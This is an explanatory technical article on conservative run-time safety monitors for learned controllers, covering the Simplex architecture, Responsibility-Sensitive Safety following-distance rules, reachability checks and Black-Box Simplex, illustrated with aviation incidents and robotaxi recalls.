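# Conservative safety monitors for learned controllers: how to design them, act on their alarms and argue their safety

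## What a conservative monitor does and where it is used

A conservative safety monitor checks each action that a more capable controller proposes and blocks any that breaks a safety rule. The controller is typically a learned one, such as a neural network trained on driving data. The monitor is separate from the controller and usually much simpler. When the monitor rejects an action, a fallback takes over. The fallback may be a simple controller or a manoeuvre prepared in advance, such as braking to a stop in the lane. Engineers have built such systems for aircraft, factories and cars under several names, including run time assurance, the Simplex architecture and doer/checker.

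The controller being monitored can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), opens with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue depended on the aircraft's state and on what a pull-up could still achieve from there, not on knowing why the pilot had stopped flying.

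Suppose a car controlled by a learned planner is following another vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The planner proposes a path ten times a second, and the monitor checks each one. The car travels 1.5 m between checks, and the monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour.

Those checks are useful only if they happen early enough. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and the car can brake at 6 m/s². From speed v, with braking a, the car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which here is about 19 m. At 15 m from the obstacle, it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. A monitor therefore has to act before contact and keep the car in recoverable states, meaning states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

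The monitor can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard is an unsafe output that the monitor fails to stop, such as a plan to hold 15 m/s when the vehicle ahead is braking hard. A false alarm is the rejection of a safe output. For example, the monitor might reject the same plan on a clear road because it classified a drifting plastic bag as a stopped car. False alarms can also be dangerous, since the driver behind may run into a car that brakes for no reason. A conservative monitor raises more false alarms in order to miss fewer hazards, but the number of checks limits how far a designer can push this trade. At 10 checks per second, a monitor that wrongly rejected one safe plan in 10,000 would do so 3.6 times an hour, though probably in bursts, because consecutive checks cover nearly the same scene.

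Counting these errors requires a judgment of each decision that is independent of the monitor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each decision of a vehicle's monitor as "allow" or "intervene", where "intervene" is correct exactly when continuing with the planner's proposal would violate a safety condition fixed beforehand. This scores the monitor only against its own rule. If the rule concerns the vehicle ahead and the planner steers into a cyclist alongside, "allow" counts as correct even though the cyclist is hurt. An assessor has to count that case as a missed hazard too.

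### Why designers add a checker

Engineers can review ordinary control code line by line and trace each branch to a requirement. They can't review a large neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that mean little individually. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three more practical problems. Networks make mistakes when conditions differ from their training data. Small malicious changes to an input can produce a confident wrong answer. The hardware that speeds networks up is built for the average case, so response times vary a good deal. Delays affect safety because a path that arrives 0.2 s late in the example car was computed for a point 3 m behind the car's current position.

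A monitor is easier to verify because it has less to do. Hobbs and colleagues point out that its verification can leave out comfort, progress and every other performance goal. Verification gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the network. It shows only that the monitor enforces its rule, and retraining the network can still change how often the monitor has to step in.

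Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with the idea, illustrates it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). The designer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one, bubble sort. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the guard checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a human could take the fast program's place.

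A program can confirm that a list is in order, but often nobody can establish that a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the state that results from the command would still lie within the stability margin, the region where the simple controller can keep control. It rejects any command that might lead outside this region and accepts all others. Proving that the switch to the simple controller happens in time is a separate problem.

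According to *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for verifying autonomous vehicles, the monitor can serve as the trusted part of the system if the designer isolates it properly and its check is sufficient for safety. For isolation, Sha requires that faults in the complex software not corrupt the simple component or prevent it from running on time and working correctly. Nesti and colleagues implemented this separation on a single chip, running the neural network under Linux in one virtual machine and the monitor, the safe controller and the sensing and actuation in another. Their experiments on two small machines, an inverted pendulum and a rover, support the fallback's value against faults in the learned part.

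Showing that the check is sufficient is harder, and isolation does not help with it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor raises confidence in safety, but that some confidence in the controller is still needed.

A designer has to defend all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation shows why test results alone rarely suffice. Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers interpret as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 paper by Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, reports that the company's electronically controlled A320 and A330/A340 families had flown a little over 40 million hours in total, about 4% of a billion. The rest of the confidence has to come from argument about the design,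 and a small component with a narrow job is much easier to argue about than a large network.

### Origins in factories and aircraft

The Simplex architecture was first developed for factories that were afraid to change working software, not for machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) includes an anecdote about a research department that improves a production process and proves the change on a pilot plant. The line manager refuses to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs has left and the last attempt to modify them shut the process down.

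The standard protection at the time was to run the same software on several computers and take the majority output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a bug, because every copy contains it. It also produces what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority vote discards the improvement. If they upgrade the majority and the new version is faulty, the system fails.

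Simplex allows two controllers to give different outputs as long as both meet the stated requirements, and it judges the new controller by whether the plant stays within its safety limits. Where a plant cannot safely stop, a trusted "safety unit" sits between the new software and everything outside its module, so that it can lock the new software out. The designers demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum controlled by a personal computer. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and they reported that control performance could improve but not degrade. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the method to control engineers as a way to change software safely while the system is running. Sha stated the general principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity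 to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha chaired, reads it as a technique for combining any two algorithms so that the pair has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In principle, extending this design to learned controllers is simple. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a typical version for cars, in which machine learning plans the motion and the baseline controller drives by a predefined rule that is guaranteed safe in certain situations. That limit matters because a road contains other people, who are harder to model than a pendulum, whose motion follows a short equation. Nesti and colleagues met a mild form of this difficulty in their tests. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the safe controller recovers, but for the rover they instead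 used a "safety envelope" that limits things like speed and distance to obstacles.

Aircraft also use paired channels. According to Traverse and colleagues, Concorde's autopilot computers already had a command channel, which performs the computer's task, and a monitoring channel, which ensures that the command channel operates correctly. In the later Airbus flight-control computers, each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. When their results diverge significantly, the channel that detects the failure cuts the computer's outputs, and a standby computer takes over almost at once. Four such computers can handle pitch control on the A340-600, and one is enough to control the aircraft. Boeing's 777 is closer to Simplex. According to Sha, its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the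 control laws of the older 747.

Cutting the outputs is a safe response only where the machine can do without them. Traverse and colleagues report that this was true of the first digital systems on the A310, which moved slats, flaps and spoilers. A runaway surface could be catastrophic, but losing the function only gave the crew more work. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) finds the same assumption in the general pattern, in which a monitor disconnects a complex function or marks its output invalid. The assumption fails for a driverless car at 15 m/s, which still has to go somewhere when it has no valid path. The automotive version therefore adds a fallback as a third member, and engineers call the pattern doer/checker/fallback.

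### Waymo and NVIDIA

Waymo has described an arrangement of this kind in its robotaxis. Its December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* mentions a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path violates a limit or risks a collision.

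Waymo's layer differs somewhat from the small verified checker of the Simplex papers. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it incorporates techniques like reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward and penalty. If learned components help decide whether to reject a plan, the claim that the checker is easy to verify needs its own justification, which Waymo does not give in these posts. The posts also omit the rules and thresholds, how often the layer rejects a plan, how many rejections are false alarms, and what the car does after a rejection. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to its December account, the model that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them.

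Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) adds that each car has two computing units that normally run full parallel workloads, and that one takes over if the other has a fault. Duplicate hardware is a sensible precaution against a computer failing but, as Sha and colleagues observed of replication in 1995, it does not protect against a design error that both copies share. Waymo does not say which hardware the validation layer runs on.

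NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA and describes it as an end-to-end AI stack that does the core driving, with a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. End-to-end means that one trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions. "Classical" presumably means that engineers wrote the rules by hand, which would put this design nearer to the original idea than Waymo's, but NVIDIA gives no detail. It also does not explain which stack prevails when they differ, or whether they share sensors. NVIDIA cites the car's five-star Euro NCAP rating, but that rating covers the whole vehicle and does not show how often one stack corrected the other. The CLA system is level 2 driver assistance, so a human has to supervise it and can step in, whereas Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel.

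### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Not everyone in the industry accepts that a driving network needs the structure Waymo puts around it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' paraphrase, these companies say that such systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. If they are right, newer companies could reach the road faster, without repeating Waymo's fifteen years of work.

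Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet Waymo's safety standard for a service as large as its own, because even the largest models still hallucinate and a car cannot retry after a mistake. In the August post, Waymo adds that nobody can easily see how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. These worries are reasonable, and Waymo says it has tried the same tools, but it has published no comparison. Waymo also has a commercial interest. Axios notes that the safety standards it wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest record, and concludes that Waymo's experience does not settle the debate.

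The argument combines two questions that a designer can answer separately: whether one network should do the driving, and whether something else should check what it proposes. For the CLA, NVIDIA answers yes to both. It is unclear from the Axios account whether Tesla, Wayve or Waabi runs any separate check. Waymo's safety record does not settle the second question either. The company claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that result reflects the planner, sensors, maps and validation layer together. A count of the crashes that the validation layer alone prevented would be much stronger evidence, but Waymo's posts do not include one.

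## Choosing the rule the monitor enforces

To decide what a monitor will forbid, the designer first lists the hazards, meaning the ways the machine could hurt someone. For the example car, these include running into the vehicle ahead, hitting a cyclist alongside, leaving the road and losing grip in deep water. The designer then restates each hazard as a condition that a computer can check from measurements. For example, "do not hit the vehicle ahead" becomes "the gap to the vehicle ahead stays above zero". Finally, the designer adds the margin that the fallback needs to stop the car.

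### Conditions on the whole machine

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, recommend taking the monitor's conditions from the safety case, which deals with the safety of the whole system. They advise against using the controller's own requirements, even though engineers have already written these down. A planner, for instance, might be required to deliver a path within 0.1 s and never propose a bend tighter than the car can steer. Critical software generally meets its written requirements, so a monitor that checks them again will rarely find anything. The faults that remain are often in the requirements themselves.

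They illustrate this with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe on 8 February 2005, while flying from Hong Kong to London. The crew found the tanks feeding those engines empty and the tanks feeding the other two very low, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. They declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers control the pumps that move fuel between the tanks, and the computer that appears healthier sends the commands. Both had known faults that day, and the one selected as healthier produced correct commands but could not transmit them to the pumps.

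The A340 also had an independent monitor that generated a warning when fuel levels fell too low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. In hindsight, Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. The same reasoning applies to cars. A car's monitor should check that the car can still stop behind the vehicle ahead, regardless of which component would be at fault if it couldn't.

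A monitor that enforces the conditions in the safety case is redundant if the safety case is sound, because the designer has already shown that the controller meets those conditions. The monitor protects against a mistake in that demonstration, but not against a hazard that the safety case omits, since nobody will have written a condition for it.

### Recoverable states

Hobbs and colleagues write each condition as a function φ(x) that must never fall below zero, where x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. In their example, two aircraft fly in formation and must stay at least 30 m apart, so φ is the distance between them minus 30. The states that satisfy every condition make up the allowed set. A wingman 31 m from the leader is in the allowed set, but he may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend before the gap falls below 30 m.

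The monitor therefore has to keep the machine within the smaller set of recoverable states. The size of this set depends on the fallback, which takes control after an alarm. The example car stops in 19 m if the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², but needs 28 m at 4 m/s². A car 22 m from a stationary obstacle can therefore recover with the stronger fallback but not with the weaker one. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set of states within which some permissible controller could keep the machine. If a designer can't work out the recoverable states in advance, the monitor can instead predict at run time what the fallback would achieve.

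Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, makes the fallback part of the rule. He defines a rule as a condition that the monitor can check instantly from current measurements, paired with a "proper response" that the car carries out when the condition is about to fail. The rule is valid if the response avoids a collision from every state that meets the condition. A designer who later softens the response's braking for comfort therefore has to recalculate the condition.

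### The minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of such rules for road vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its simplest rule gives the minimum gap between a car and the vehicle ahead in the same lane. The worst case it allows for is that the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the car behind takes a moment to respond and may even speed up in that moment, and then it brakes to a stop. The required gap is

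d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the vehicle ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car behind may accelerate during it. After that, the car behind brakes at b or more, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both vehicles in the running example travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The terms are then as follows:

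- vρ is the distance the car covers at its current speed before it responds, which is 7.5 m.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance if it accelerates during that half second, which is about 0.4 m.
- (v + aρ)²/(2b) is its braking distance. The car has reached 16.5 m/s by now, so it needs 34.0 m.
- u²/(2B) is the distance in which the vehicle ahead stops, which is 14.1 m. The formula subtracts it because the car behind can use that stretch of road too.

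The result is about 27.8 m.

The formula compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by proving that the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. The proof requires b to be smaller than B, so that once the speeds are equal, the vehicle ahead slows faster and the gap can only shrink. If a designer set b above B, the vehicles could be closest while both were still moving, and the formula would not cover that case. The zero replaces a negative result, which occurs when the vehicle ahead is much faster. At 30 m/s, that vehicle would need 56 m to stop and the formula would give −14 m, so any gap would be enough.

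The rule also has to keep the car safe over a whole journey. When the gap becomes too short, RSS lets the car do anything during the response time except accelerate at more than a. The car must then brake at b or more, and stay still if it stops, until the gap is long enough again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that a car following this rule never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle never reverses or brakes harder than B.

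In 2022, Hasuo pointed out that the existing proofs of RSS rules were done on paper, and that human errors are easy to imagine in complicated scenarios. For motion along the lane, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then gave a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous movement. The project also generated Python code from the model, and monitors that measure how closely simulated cars match it. The mathematics of this rule is therefore well supported, and an assessor should spend more time on the numbers that go into it.

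### How the assumptions decide the verdict

Suppose the learned planner proposes a following distance of 20 m. Whether the monitor should flag this depends on the values the designer chose. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses example values that Hasuo quotes.

| Assumptions | Required gap | Following at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4, B = 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | In breach |
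| Stronger fallback, b = 6 | 16.5 m | Acceptable |
| Slower response, ρ = 0.6 s | 30.8 m | In breach |
| No acceleration before responding, a = 0 | 21.6 m | In breach |
| No limit on B | 41.9 m | In breach |
| Hasuo's example: ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b = 4, B = 8 | 20.9 m | In breach |

In the worst case at 20 m, the car stops with 3.5 m to spare if the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², but collides at about 8 m/s if it brakes at only 4 m/s². So b should be the deceleration the fallback can achieve on the most slippery road in the operating domain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, but the monitor then has to detect those conditions.

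The response time has to include the 0.1 s between checks as well as the time to sense the braking, compute a response and apply the brakes. Each extra tenth of a second adds almost 3 m to the gap, about twice the distance the car covers in that time at constant speed, because the car may be accelerating.

B is harder to choose because the car behind can't know how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. If that vehicle brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is almost 3 m shorter, and a car that kept exactly 27.8 m behind could hit it. A vehicle that runs into a parked lorry stops in an even shorter distance. Hasuo sets aside such events by comparing them to a comet hitting the vehicle ahead, for which nobody would hold the driver behind responsible.

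That comparison reflects the purpose of RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a car that never causes an accident, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in by traffic can't stop other cars from driving into it. That standard is a reasonable basis for deciding who is liable, but an assessor estimating how many people will be hurt also has to count the collisions that RSS's assumptions exclude.

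A monitor can also do harm by correctly enforcing a badly chosen limit. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. One of its monitors checked for faults in a data bus, a shared link that carries data between the aircraft's systems. The designers had classed any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible data, which the monitor treated as a sign of a fault. The stalling aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor registered a fault and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

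The monitor worked as its designers had specified. The limit may well have suited ordinary flight, but the aircraft exceeded it just when the pilots most needed their instruments. A car's monitor would repeat the mistake if it assumed that any reading of the vehicle ahead slowing at more than 8 m/s² was a sensor error and discarded it. Littlewood and Rushby doubt there was a much better condition for the A300, given the limits of that subsystem. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and suggest alternatives such as a fault-tolerant data bus.

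### Hazards that resist a simple rule

A formula works for following distance because the outcome depends mostly on a few positions and speeds. Several recent US robotaxi recalls concern hazards that are harder to reduce to numbers. Manufacturers report these recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes their accounts.

Flooding is one such hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

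The car had detected the hazard but lacked a suitable rule for responding to it. A rule against entering any standing water would have stopped it, but would also stop cars at harmless puddles. The danger depends on depth and current, which are hard to judge from the surface. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. A monitor can easily check a restriction like that, but the restriction also withdraws service from roads that turn out to be dry.

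The law clearly requires a car to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some set off too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company attributes this to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The software sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and moved it. The feature was not new, but it had this effect only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

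RSS avoids this kind of conflict in its basic rules. Each nearby vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and a car that obeys the lowest limit obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would break down if a rule required the car to speed up, for example to escape a vehicle approaching fast from behind, because the vehicle in front might be braking. "Do not hold up a bus" is a rule of that kind. A sensible design would leave such rules to the planner and give the monitor only rules that hold the car back. A monitor that kept the car stopped while the arm was out would have blocked these departures if it had detected the arm. Waymo says its validation layer checks traffic law but does not mention the layer in the recall report.

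The recall remedy changed the software to prioritize staying stopped for the bus. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that NHTSA was investigating whether an update from late 2025 had failed. It also reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. If the update did fail, the conflict between the two rules was probably not the only cause.

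Closed lanes are difficult mainly because a car has to recognise them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. In six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

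Waymo updated the software in June, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of recall filings from November 2026. None of the entries caused a collision. Cones, patrol cars or work vehicles marked the closures, and the last three entries came after Waymo had tightened its operating limits. The rule "stay out of closed lanes" is short, but a monitor cannot identify a closed lane from any single measurement. It needs some way to recognise closures, probably a learned one, and that brings back some of the uncertainty the monitor was supposed to remove. Smoke presents a similar problem. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) concerns a recall of 105 robotaxis made by Zoox, an Amazon company.

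Some rules also depend on the past. Tiền Phong describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly in May when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When they cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle, because the software had not kept the stop command in force. Hasuo's definition allows a condition to refer only to the current values of physical quantities, and at that moment the car could not detect any signal. The designer therefore has to store the command as part of the state and specify what cancels it.

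Hasuo accepts that no list of rules will be complete soon, because each rule covers one driving scenario and needs its own proof. He argues that an incomplete list is still useful, since the monitor protects the scenarios it covers and the learned controller operates as well as it can in the rest. That is a fair reason to build the monitor, but an incomplete list leaves every uncovered hazard to the learned controller. The designer should list those hazards and say what else controls each one, as Waymo did by restricting operation near possible floods.

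### What stricter rules cost

A designer who is unsure of a number can choose a more cautious one, but this makes the car harder to share a road with. With no limit on B, the rule treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. As a rough calculation, if every car is 5 m long and drives at 15 m/s, one lane can carry about 2,500 cars an hour with gaps of 16.5 m, 1,650 with gaps of 27.8 m and 1,150 with gaps of 41.9 m. Longer gaps also leave room for other drivers to cut in. A car that merges into the middle of a 27.8 m gap leaves only about 11 m behind it, and the monitor then has to slow its own car even though that car's planner did not cause the short gap.

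Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give lane changes as another example. If a rule allowed a change only when no other driver would have to adjust speed at all, a car in dense traffic might never find a gap and would block the lane while it waited. They want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

Overcautious cars can also injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation that linked dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers to sudden stops and other driving mistakes. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there. The injury data are incomplete, and Engadget does not say whether a planner, a monitor or some other component ordered the stops. The injuries still show that a rule that brakes the car whenever there is doubt creates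 its own safety risk, which the designer has to weigh when setting the alarm.

A better fallback can shorten the required gap without more optimistic assumptions about the vehicle ahead. Hasuo cites work in which the car can swerve as well as brake, so it can recover from more states and follow more closely. In the running example, raising the fallback's braking from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the required gap by 11 m, but the driver behind must then be able to brake just as hard.

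## Checking, correcting or replacing the controller's output

The monitor must apply the designer's chosen safety rule to each proposed action. It can hand control to the fallback, adjust the command slightly or choose a different plan. All these methods have to predict what the machine will do next, and they differ mainly in how far ahead they predict and how much of the work the designer can finish before the machine runs.

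### Simplex switching

A Simplex monitor accepts a command only if it predicts that the machine will still be in a recoverable state one decision period later. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path along a sidewalk. The main controller uses reinforcement learning, and the fallback is a simpler controller with a stability proof. A state is recoverable if the fallback can return the robot from it to the path without breaking the 1 m limit.

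In the running example, the half-second response time includes the 0.1 s between checks, which leaves 0.4 s for the fallback to start braking once it takes over. As before, the car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that delay, the fallback then brakes at 4 m/s², and the vehicle ahead may brake at 8 m/s². With both vehicles at 15 m/s, the gap the monitor requires depends on what the planner wants to do in the next 0.1 s:

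| Proposed command | Smallest gap at which the monitor accepts it |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| Hold speed | 26.5 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 25.6 m |

The first figure equals the minimum following distance calculated earlier, because that rule is based on the worst command the planner could give. A monitor that checks the actual command can let the car follow slightly closer under the same assumptions.

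The safety proof needs three assumptions. The first is that the machine starts in a recoverable state. The second is that the fallback, started from any recoverable state, keeps the machine in recoverable states. The third is that the monitor accepts a command only if every state the machine could be in, up to and including the next check, is recoverable.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state at one check. If the monitor accepts the command, the machine will be in a recoverable state at the next check, because the monitor tested for that. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback takes over, and the second assumption gives the same result. The argument then repeats from the next check. Since no recoverable state breaks the safety rule, the machine never breaks it. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller picks its commands, so it holds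 even if that controller is faulty.

A monitor that tests only the current state can hand over to the fallback too late. Suppose the gap to the vehicle ahead is 25.2 m and the fallback needs 25.0 m if it takes over immediately. The current state is recoverable, so the monitor lets the planner accelerate at 3 m/s². If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment, then 0.1 s later the gap is 25.1 m but the fallback needs 27.8 m. The monitor hands over at the next check, but in the worst case the car still hits the vehicle ahead at about 4.6 m/s.

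A correct check that finishes late causes the same problem. If the car is at exactly 27.8 m and the check overruns by one period, the response takes 0.6 s and the worst-case collision happens at about 4.8 m/s. The designer therefore has to know the longest time a check can take, not just the average.

The prediction also has to match the real machine. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on a robot that makes a decision every 0.05 s, reversing the main controller's steering to imitate a fault. In four sets of 1,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations as the monitor, predicting one period ahead always kept the robot within its 1 m limit. On the real robot, the same monitor let it stray by as much as 11.4 m.

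When the monitor predicted ten periods ahead, there were only three violations, all in tests that switched between two fallback controllers. Predicting fifteen periods ahead, or 0.75 s, kept every deviation below 0.69 m. The longer prediction made up for effects that the monitor's equations left out, such as wheel slip and motor delays. But the experimenters found the 0.75 s by trial, so the proof does not show that it would be enough on another surface or at a higher speed. They also tested the monitor, predicting twelve periods ahead, with a neural network that had learned to imitate a human operator. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, with about one brief intervention per run, but there were only three runs.

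### Run-time reachability

When measurements are noisy or other road users could do several different things, the monitor needs to check all the states the machine could enter, not just one predicted state. Reachability analysis computes this set. The monitor starts from every state consistent with its current measurements and moves the set forward in small time steps, using a model of the machine and limits on disturbances and on other vehicles' behaviour. If any part of the set breaks the safety rule or leaves the recoverable states, the monitor rejects the command. An accepted command is safe as long as disturbances and other vehicles stay within the assumed limits and the computed set includes every state the machine could enter.

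These sets grow quickly. Suppose the car holds 15 m/s and the vehicle ahead may do anything between braking at 8 m/s² and accelerating at 3 m/s². After one second, the gap could be up to 4 m shorter or 1.5 m longer. After two seconds, it could be up to 16 m shorter or 6 m longer. If the prediction kept the car at the same speed for several seconds whatever happened, the monitor would reject almost every plan. A more sensible prediction uses the planner's command for a short period and then the fallback, which would take over if the vehicle ahead braked.

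The computation also makes the monitor more conservative. Software usually stores a set as a simple shape, such as a box, but the true set is often curved, so the new box drawn around it at each step includes some states the machine cannot reach. This excess builds up from step to step, which engineers call the wrapping effect, and it causes false alarms.

According to Jäger and colleagues, accurate methods for nonlinear machines are usually too slow to run while the machine is operating. They avoid this on their own robot by doing most of the computation beforehand. A laptop took about 100 minutes to compute the recoverable states for one fallback configuration, divided by how sharply the path bends. On the robot, the monitor only looks up the parts that apply to the path ahead. This took an average of 0.028 ms and at most 4.13 ms over 81,749 decisions, with 50 ms available for each. The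 times varied widely, and the longest time in a test is not a proven upper limit.

### Black-Box Simplex

Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback that somebody has verified, together with a map of the states it can recover from. For many nonlinear machines, there is no direct way to construct either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking a complete escape plan before accepting each command. The steps are as follows:

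1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified fallback controller adds further commands to it, so that the sequence ends somewhere safe. For a car, this could mean pulling over and stopping.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence, or computes reachable sets if there is uncertainty. It accepts the sequence only if the machine obeys the safety rule throughout and would go on obeying it indefinitely if the last command were repeated.
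4. If the monitor accepts the sequence, it stores it and carries out the first command. If it rejects the sequence, or runs out of time, it carries out the next command from the last sequence it accepted.

The proof is another induction. The monitor begins with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another that it has checked, so it always has a sequence that is safe from the current state. Neither controller needs verification, though the monitor and the model of the machine still do. A slow check reduces performance somewhat but does not endanger the machine, which is a major advantage over ordinary Simplex. The designer does need a final state that is safe indefinitely, which may be true of a car parked at the roadside but probably not of one stopped in a motorway lane.

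This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected everything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the learned controller always keeps control. Every command it gives must leave the machine recoverable, the fallback controller must find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe sequence. Real fallback controllers will sometimes miss a safe continuation, and each miss causes a false alarm.

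Mehmood and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, robots started on a circle and each headed for the opposite side. The experimenters made the controllers less reliable by cutting short their optimisation. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposed sequences. All the robots arrived, and they never came closer to each other than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot scenario, computing reachable sets took about 1.5 ms with measurement errors and 2 ms with disturbances. The robots' simple linear motion made the computation much easier than it would be for most vehicles.

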